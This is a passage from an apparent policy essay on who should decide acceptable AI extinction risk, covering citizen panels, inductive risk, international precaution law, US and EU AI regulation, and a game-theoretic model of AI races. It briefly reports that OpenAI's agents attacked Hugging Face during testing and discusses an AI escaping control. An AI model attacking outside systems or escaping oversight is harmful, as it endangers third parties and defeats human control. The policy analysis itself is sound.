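The People's Panel on AI met in London in the autumn of 2023, in the same week as the British government's AI Safety Summit. Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have more say over data, recruited 11 people to reflect the diversity of England. They attended talks at the AI Fringe, a series of public events held around the time of the summit. Their recommendations, which they worked on with facilitators, included a global body to govern AI with citizens among its members, more transparency, and training for people whose jobs would change. The panel had no formal role in the summit, and it is hard to trace any policy to it.

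Eleven people are also too few to represent a country. If 30% of the public wanted to stop AI development, about 8% of random 11-person panels would still have a majority who wanted to. Fewer than one in a thousand 60-person panels would.

The Belgian government convened a panel of 60 citizens, chosen by lot, for three weekends between February and April 2024, while Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the European Union. The citizens heard from specialists, and their report to Belgian and European politicians broadly welcomed AI that serves people and remains under human supervision. But European negotiators had agreed on the EU's AI Act the previous December, and the European Parliament passed it in March, before the panel had finished, so the report could at most influence how governments applied the law.

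The British juries probably had the most effect because the regulator that would write the guidance had asked the question. None of these groups had to decide how large a risk of extinction would be acceptable, so mini-publics may not handle that question as sensibly.

Learning more about a technology doesn't necessarily calm people. During Britain's national debate on genetically modified crops in 2003, the organizers asked 77 people who weren't involved in the campaigns to meet, spend two weeks learning about the subject, and meet again. Their worries about the risks hardened, but they also became more willing to accept that the technology might bring medical benefits or help poorer countries.

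### Why experts can't settle it alone

Scientists have to choose between risking false alarms and risking missed warnings even before a regulator sees their results. Philosophers call the chance of making such a mistake inductive risk. Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) gives the example of research on dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers three times between 1978 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours because some slides were borderline. A pathologist who counts every doubtful slide as cancer may cause needless regulation, while one who counts none may leave people exposed. An AI tester faces the same choice when a model gives a novice partly useful advice about a pathogen.

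The same problem returns when a government decides whether to act. Suppose a precaution would remove a danger completely. If *F* is the loss from a false alarm, *M* the loss from a missed warning and *p* the probability that the danger is real, the government should act when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Two citizens can accept the same expert estimate of a 5% risk and still want opposite policies. If one thinks a missed warning would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, she would act only when the risk is above 10%. If the other thinks it would be 99 times as bad, he would act when the risk is above 1%. A computer scientist has no special knowledge of which ratio is right.

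The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that scientists could avoid such judgements by reporting probabilities and letting other people decide what to do. Experts should follow his advice as far as they can. But the pathologists had to classify the slides before anyone could calculate a probability from them, and for the gravest AI risks there is no reliable probability to report. Douglas argues that values may affect how much evidence a scientist asks for, but can't take the place of evidence. Wanting a ban, for example, gives a researcher no extra reason to believe that AI is dangerous.

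Sheila Jasanoff, who studies how governments use science, adds in *Technologies of Humility* (2003) that experts often leave out who would be hurt, who would benefit, and who chose the question. At Asilomar, for example, scientists confined the discussion to safety. Meta's 2023 forum on AI, run with researchers at Stanford University, was also limited. About 1,500 people in four countries were asked to discuss how chatbots should behave, but not whether Meta should build more powerful ones.

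Who benefits from AI matters at least as much as how large the risk is. A 1% risk might be worth taking for a treatment that everyone can have, but not for higher profits at five companies.

### Doubts about public judgement

The philosopher Jason Brennan argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that people have a right to competent decisions, because ignorant voters impose the consequences on everyone else. The AI forecasts that Todd scored give his argument some support, since the public was among the groups that missed by the most. This is a good reason not to rely on the public to predict how fast AI will improve. It is a weaker reason to let experts decide how much danger other people should live with, since experts can also be careless with risks that fall on others.

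Fear can lead to bad choices. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this switch caused about 1,500 additional road deaths over the following year. A public frightened of AI might demand a ban so broad that it covered medical software.

So far, public opinion on AI doesn't look much like panic. In March 2026, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). By late September, after the Hugging Face break-in and Jacob Coxon's widely read resignation, the figure was 53%. The question was about daily life, so fear for human survival may have risen more than these figures show. But more people in the September poll wanted a slowdown than a halt.

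Harry Collins and Robert Evans make a more careful objection in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002). They accept that people without credentials sometimes know things that scientists don't, and argue that anyone with relevant experience should have a say on technical questions, while the public as a whole should have a say only on political ones. Parents who feared the MMR vaccine were entitled to a view on how a government should treat families that refuse it, but being parents did not help them judge whether the vaccine causes autism. Similarly, the 73% of Americans who are worried about human survival are not evidence that AI threatens it.

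That seems right, but as Jasanoff and other critics replied, somebody has to decide which questions are technical. The answer to "Is this model safe enough to release?" depends partly on technical facts, such as how often testers got past the model's safeguards. But "enough" also requires a judgement about how much danger is acceptable, and an expert who answers the whole question makes that judgement for everyone.

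### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

Governments often assume that people would accept expert advice if they understood the facts. *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992), by the sociologist Brian Wynne, examines a case in which this assumption failed. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, rain left radioactive caesium on the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. That June the government restricted the movement and slaughter of sheep there. Officials expected the restrictions to last about three weeks, because they thought the caesium would soon become locked in the soil.

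The scientists' prediction was wrong because they had relied on studies of clay soils, while much of upland Cumbria is acid peat, in which caesium stays available to plants. Grass took it up, sheep ate the grass, and the last restrictions in Britain remained until 2012. Officials also advised farmers to keep their sheep in the valleys, where the grass was less contaminated, but the farmers knew that the valleys had too little grass and that they needed it for winter feed. In one experiment, scientists penned sheep on plots treated with a mineral meant to absorb the caesium. Farmers warned that hill sheep do badly when penned, and the scientists later abandoned the experiment.

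Many of the farmers already distrusted the authorities because of Sellafield, a nearby nuclear site that had a serious fire in 1957, when it was called Windscale. Some suspected that the site had caused the contamination and that Chernobyl was a convenient excuse. The farmers doubted the scientists because the scientists had been confidently wrong, had ignored what the farmers knew about sheep, and represented institutions with a history of secrecy, so a leaflet about caesium would not have helped much.

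Collins and Evans read the case differently from Wynne. They see the farmers as experts on sheep, so the farmers' success doesn't show that laypeople in general should judge technical questions. On their reading, AI testers should still listen to nurses, teachers and network engineers, who will notice failures that the testers miss in the laboratory.

Knowledge can drive people further apart. In a 2012 study of about 1,500 Americans, the legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues found that the most scientifically literate people were more culturally divided over climate change than the least literate. Opinion on AI is less partisan so far, but it could divide in the same way if politicians make it a mark of party loyalty.

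Buchanan encountered a mild version of the Cumbrian problem in his focus groups. When he explained that data centres keep services such as GPS and Netflix running, some participants replied that these already worked fine and asked why anyone needed more data centres. They understood his explanation of what data centres do, but they wanted to know who would gain from building more.

### What citizens and experts owe each other

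It is fair to expect citizens to use Goldman's criteria before trusting an expert, but not to read technical papers. It is also fair to expect them to say how much safety they want and what they would give up for it. They should also try to keep their dislike of technology companies from affecting their judgement of the danger, which is hard when those companies are the main source of information. Serving on a mini-public is a reasonable duty if the government pays people for their time, as it does jurors.

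Citizens who have the right to decide can still delegate the details. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, people wanted scientific organizations and government regulators to have more say than AI companies over how advanced AI develops. Voters who set the acceptable level of danger and let a regulator write the tests keep their authority as long as they can replace the politicians who oversee the regulator.

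Experts who report a test to the public should also say how they treated borderline results and which mistake they tried harder to avoid, so that readers who would have chosen differently can adjust for those choices. They should say where their evidence stops applying, which the scientists in Cumbria failed to do about peat. They should also correct exaggerations by people on their own side, who are the least likely to listen to anyone else. A government that convenes citizens should do so before it has decided, and then explain in writing which recommendations it rejected and why.

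Even a well-informed national majority has limited authority over this risk. Americans, who are about 4% of the world's population, may accept a danger to themselves in return for better medicine or faster growth, but a superintelligence that escaped control in California could also kill people in Italy and South Korea, who had no vote.

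## What governments have done and whether one can act alone

Druzin and colleagues argue that international law requires every state to protect people, including those abroad, from the possibility that AI will cause human extinction. Italians and South Koreans may therefore have a claim on the US government, even though they can't vote in American elections. Governments have mostly acted on AI for reasons other than this duty, and few have asked developers to prove that their systems are safe.

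### A duty under international law

The argument of Druzin and colleagues has four steps:

1. Precaution is a general principle of international law. It began with the environment, and treaties have since extended it to chemicals, biotechnology and food safety.
2. AI meets the conditions for applying it. Many leading experts fear serious and irreversible harm, and under the Rio Declaration a lack of certainty doesn't excuse delay. When small island states made the same case about climate change in 1991, their spokesman said, "The proof, we fear, will kill us."
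3. The right to life requires states to protect people as well as to refrain from killing them. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, expects states to act on "reasonably foreseeable threats", including those from private companies, diseases and floods.
4. The duty extends across borders. In 2017 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights advised that a state can be responsible for serious environmental damage abroad that starts on its territory.

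Druzin and colleagues conclude that states must regulate and supervise AI development and punish those responsible when it kills people. They would also like developers to have to prove that a product is safe before selling it, since developers hold most of the relevant information. They admit that this reading of the precautionary principle lacks enough international support.

Whether precaution is a general principle of international law is disputed. The World Trade Organization panel that ruled against Europe over genetically modified crops in 2006 noted that no international court had authoritatively recognized it as one. In 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to treat precaution as reversing the burden of proof. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held in 2024 that states must apply precaution to greenhouse gases that pollute the sea, but extending that duty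 to superintelligence would be a large step.

The third step also has less support than it seems to. Most of the human-rights precedents concern dangers that people already understood, such as a reservoir or a waste site near homes. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 case in which Torres Strait Islanders complained about Australia's response to rising seas, because the committee considered harm 10 to 15 years away. The committee found that Australia had violated other rights, but it found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to act. A government accused of neglecting superintelligence would presumably argue that it also had time.

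Enforcement is the biggest problem. Human-rights treaties bind states, not companies. Druzin and colleagues rely on them partly because they come with courts and committees that hear complaints. But the US doesn't let individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee, and China has never ratified the treaty it oversees. Druzin and colleagues answer that the right to life also binds states through custom, which may be true, but custom doesn't give an Italian a court in which to sue either government.

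The principle may be more useful as a defence for governments that choose to act. In a 2001 dispute over asbestos, the World Trade Organization's appeal body accepted that a government may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. If Europe blocked an American AI model as too dangerous and the US called this a trade barrier, Europe's lawyers could cite that ruling.

### The case for cost-benefit analysis

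A White House order requires American agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of major rules, so an agency that wants to regulate AI bears most of the burden of proof. Phillips-Robins (2022) argues in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis* that agencies should keep using this method for catastrophic risks. He considers the precautionary principle unjustified in theory and too vague in practice, and thinks cost-benefit analysis is too well established to replace.

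He mainly argues against the claim that some probabilities are unknowable. The economist Milton Friedman pointed out that people act as if they had probabilities even when they decline to state them. Someone may say that nobody can know the chance of a terrorist attack on the New York subway tomorrow, but if they take the train to work, they evidently think it is tiny. An official also can't avoid choosing, because leaving AI unregulated is a choice.

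This shows that every policy implies some estimate, but the estimate may be poor. Even a tiny cut in the risk of extinction can justify a large expense, so an agency can easily justify a rule it favours by assuming a big enough reduction, or reject one it opposes by assuming a smaller one.

Phillips-Robins recognizes this danger. When the numbers depend on tiny probabilities of enormous losses, he would have agencies explain in words why they expect a rule to help. He also proposes that they report regularly on catastrophic risks in their field and stop ignoring risks just because they fall below an arbitrary threshold. The Biden administration revised the official guidance on cost-benefit analysis in 2023, but the Trump administration restored the 2003 version in 2025.

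The Rio Declaration's approach and cost-benefit analysis are more similar than they sound. The Rio Declaration calls for "cost-effective" measures, meaning the cheapest way to reach a goal. In cost-benefit analysis, governments also judge whether the goal is worth reaching. For a cheap rule, such as compulsory incident reports, both would probably lead to the same decision.

### Who has to prove what

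Governments have distributed the burden of proof in very different ways:

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Main demand on developers | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for models with systemic risk | In force | Assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Developers assess themselves, and officials must find fault |
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Take reasonable care, and withhold models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Developers must justify a release |
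| California's SB 53 | In force | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | Nobody has to prove safety |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53, with faster reports | Nobody has to prove safety |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed in Congress | Undergo independent checks | Officials must justify blocking a model |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed in Congress | Obtain approval before release | Developers must earn approval |
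| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in Congress | Admit government evaluators, meet government standards | Models must pass, but the government does the testing |

The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A company can contest this, but it must supply the arguments. The duties for these models have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide revenue. For models already on the market when the duties began, companies have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to postpone the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment, did not change these dates.

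Druzin and colleagues object that the EU law does not directly confront extinction. Its main provisions don't, but companies that follow the official code of practice to show compliance must assess the risk of losing control. The bigger gap is that a company can release a model without anyone's permission. The Commission can order it off the market afterwards, but that won't help much if the company has published the weights.

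SB 1047 would have gone further by making it illegal for developers to release a model despite an unreasonable risk. Its purpose was to prevent catastrophes from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". The Chamber of Progress, an industry group, called this "speculative fiction about imagined threats of machines run amok". Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because he wanted more evidence. He also objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might have given people a false sense of security while smaller ones did harm, and that it applied strict standards regardless of whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting.

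His complaint about size is hard to reconcile with SB 53, which he signed a year later and which also covers only models above a very large computing threshold. Most of its duties fall on companies with revenue above $500 million. The more important difference is that SB 53 makes companies describe their precautions without requiring the precautions to be adequate. Companies must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York's legislature similarly passed a bill that prohibited releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version closer to California's, which requires incident reports within 72 hours.

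Besides the Sanders and Casar ban, Congress is now considering stronger rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws. This last point is a change from July, when *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) described the original FRONTIER Act as setting uniform standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

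The SAFE AI Act goes furthest of the three bills and is the only one with a Republican sponsor. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them, even internally, which matters because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, before any release. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. But apart from emergency orders to halt, most of the act would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in March 2027, companies would have until September 2028. Anthropic has waited only a few weeks between models, which suggests that many generations could appear by then.

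### Why the White House resists a slowdown

President Trump's main reason for his approach to AI is competition. "Whoever wins with AI wins," he told reporters in September, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). In January 2025 he revoked President Biden's order on AI and called for removing policies that "act as barriers to American AI innovation".

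He also thinks existing law is enough. In *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, Mills (2026) quotes him as wanting to leave regulation "exactly where it is", with the Justice Department as the main safeguard. The threat of prosecution gives companies a reason to be careful. But prosecutors can't charge anyone after an extinction, and they may struggle to prove a crime if a system does something nobody intended.

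The third reason is a preference for cooperation over compulsion. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised this approach when the White House announced its accord with six AI companies. The accord got its first deadlines on December 3. The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports January dates for control standards and board reviews. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls the accord nonbinding, and a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty.

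In practice the administration may be stricter than it sounds. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act, which requires approval before release, would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. If so, the White House already accepts that some models need checking before release. An informal arrangement is quick to set up, but a president can drop it just as quickly, and companies can't easily challenge a decision that follows no published rule.

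### Whether restraint hands China the lead

How much a country loses by restraining its companies depends on the restraint. Scher and colleagues, who drafted the ban treaty, put America's lead over the nearest Chinese company at about six months. A six-week delay like Anthropic's would use up roughly a quarter of that lead if every American company joined in. A halt of several years would erase it, while a duty to report incidents would barely reduce it. The objection is therefore a strong argument against a long halt by one country, but not against most of the rules that governments have passed.

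A country can also lose its lead without restraining its own AI developers. In early December, members of Congress questioned the head of Nvidia about chips that had allegedly reached China through a company called Megaspeed. Thieves could also copy a model's weights faster than a new model could be trained. Enforcing export controls and protecting weights would preserve a lead without making anyone build faster. A government that worries about China has good reason to do both before it gives up on safety testing.

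China has rules too. It requires companies to file security assessments before they offer many chatbots to the public, which in one sense puts the burden of proof on developers. But those assessments are largely about political content and offer little reassurance about loss of control. They also don't show that China would slow down if America did.

A government with a large market can influence foreign companies without a treaty. American and Chinese developers have to meet the EU's rules to sell advanced models there. California can regulate several of the leading companies because they are based there. These governments can spread good safety practices by acting alone, but they can't stop a company elsewhere from building a dangerous system for its own use.

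### Why rivals might press on

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses game theory to explain why rivals may race even when all of them would prefer to wait. His model has two identical players, which could be countries or companies. Each has to decide whether to launch a very powerful AI system before the other does. The payoffs depend on five quantities:

- *V*, the value of the system if it is safe
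- *π*, the probability that it is safe
- *D*, the damage to *each* player if it isn't
- *I*, the cost of launching
- *S*, the share of the value that goes to the player who comes second.

The leader and the follower can then expect:

leader = (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower = *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

Suppose the system is worth 100, has a 90% chance of being safe and costs 10 to launch, and the winner takes everything. The table shows what to expect if an unsafe system would cost each player 1,000 or 10,000.

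| What happens | Damage of 1,000 | Damage of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody launches | 0 | 0 |
| You launch first | −20 | −920 |
| Your rival launches first | −100 | −1,000 |

Both players are best off if nobody launches. But if you are sure your rival will launch unless you do, you gain 80 by going first, however bad the catastrophe would be, because you suffer the damage whoever launches. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where holding back can keep you alive.

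Players launch despite an expected loss across a range of values of the system that he calls the "suicide region". With damage of 1,000, the region runs from about 11, where going first becomes better than coming second, to about 122, where launching breaks even. A planner who counted the damage to both players would wait until the system was worth about 233. With damage of 10,000, the region extends to about 1,122, so a worse catastrophe makes irrational-looking launches possible at more values.

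### What drives the result

This result depends mostly on the assumption that your rival will launch if you don't. Suppose instead that if you hold back, your rival launches with probability *q*. With damage of 1,000, holding back is worth −100*q*, which is better than launching if *q* is below 20%. With damage of 10,000, holding back is better if *q* is below 92%. So a bigger catastrophe does deter people, unless they are almost certain that their rival will launch anyway.

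Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in a 2025 report for the RAND Corporation, reached a more hopeful result by modelling the choice before a race begins. They found that mutual restraint can be stable if the expected damage exceeds the advantage of being first. In the example above, a player who trusts the other to wait neither gains nor loses by waiting, but loses 20 by launching. Tan replies that the AI race is already under way, so each side assumes the other will accelerate. That describes the mood in Washington fairly well, but governments and companies make new decisions with every model, and they can still change what their rivals expect.

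The assumption that the winner takes everything matters too. The leading AI companies have so far stayed within months of one another, and coming second has not ruined any of them. Tan expects AI that improves itself to change this. He may be right, but the people most convinced of it will be the most tempted to launch early, even if he is wrong.

The players in the model also decide whether to launch by comparing their payoffs at a single moment. Tan assumes that safety research makes a launch safer over time, but this comparison leaves out what both sides would gain by waiting for that research. If waiting raised the chance of safety from 90% to 99%, the expected payoff from launching first would rise from -20 to 79.

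The race gets worse if you think your own system is safer than your rival's. Suppose you give yours a 90% chance of being safe and your rival's only 80%. Your expected loss from letting the rival go first is then 200 instead of 100, so the advantage of launching grows from 80 to 180. The people who worry most about safety can therefore end up racing hardest, and if each side believes its own system is safer, at least one of them is wrong.

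### What verification would change

If inspectors could show that a rival was at least two years from launching, a country could spend some of that time on safety without fear of losing. In the example, *q* would be close to zero for those two years. Tan warns that good information could have the opposite effect near the end of the race, when a country that learned it was about to lose might launch an unsafe system at once.

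He therefore wants to combine verification with a promise to share the benefits. In the example, the follower would have to receive about 48% of the value before the leader had reason to wait as long as the planner would. But a winner with overwhelming power could break the promise. Sharing would be more credible if it started earlier, for instance with joint ownership of the most powerful systems while neither side was ahead.

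Tan's other remedy is a deposit that a developer would lose if it launched without an independent safety certificate. In theory, the deposit should be twice the damage to each player, because the launch endangers both. Nobody could post that much for a risk of extinction, but a smaller deposit would still discourage some unsafe launches. A government could require a deposit from its own companies, but it would need a treaty to require one from a rival country's companies.

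In the model, a serious accident also won't slow the race unless it leads governments to change the payoffs. Events since July fit this prediction only partly. Anthropic delayed an AI model, but the governments have yet to agree on anything that would make slowing down safer for the first country to do so.

### International efforts

The US and China have at least begun to talk about AI. They held their first AI dialogue in September, apart from a 2024 meeting in Geneva, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, President Xi said that AI must remain "always under human control", and the two governments planned another exchange for November. They also adopted Trump's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence", which may make it harder to distinguish today's systems from future ones.

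Reports differ slightly on what else they agreed. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that they agreed to establish a channel for AI-related incidents. Mills says only that they agreed to discuss a notification mechanism, and quotes the US trade representative as reporting "no specific new AI developments". Either way, the arrangement is for telling the other side when something has gone wrong. It would not let either country check how close the other was to building a dangerous system.

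The United Nations has more members but even less power over developers. In 2025 its General Assembly created an independent scientific panel of 40 experts to assess AI's opportunities, risks and effects each year, and in early 2026 it appointed the members despite American objections. The panel's reports are meant to inform policy without prescribing it. They could give governments a shared account of the evidence, much as the UN climate panel's reports do, but the new panel can't make companies give it access to their laboratories. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council, where the US and China can each veto any binding decision.

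The Council of Europe, a human-rights organization separate from the EU, adopted the first binding treaty on AI in May 2024. The treaty requires members to consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban, but it lets them decide and largely exempts national security.

Modest arrangements can lead to stronger ones. The US and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and nine years later they agreed to limit their nuclear missiles. By then each could count the other's missile silos by satellite. Satellites can also find large data centres, but they can't show what the computers inside are training, so an agreement to slow AI would need inspectors or monitoring equipment that neither country has yet agreed to admit.
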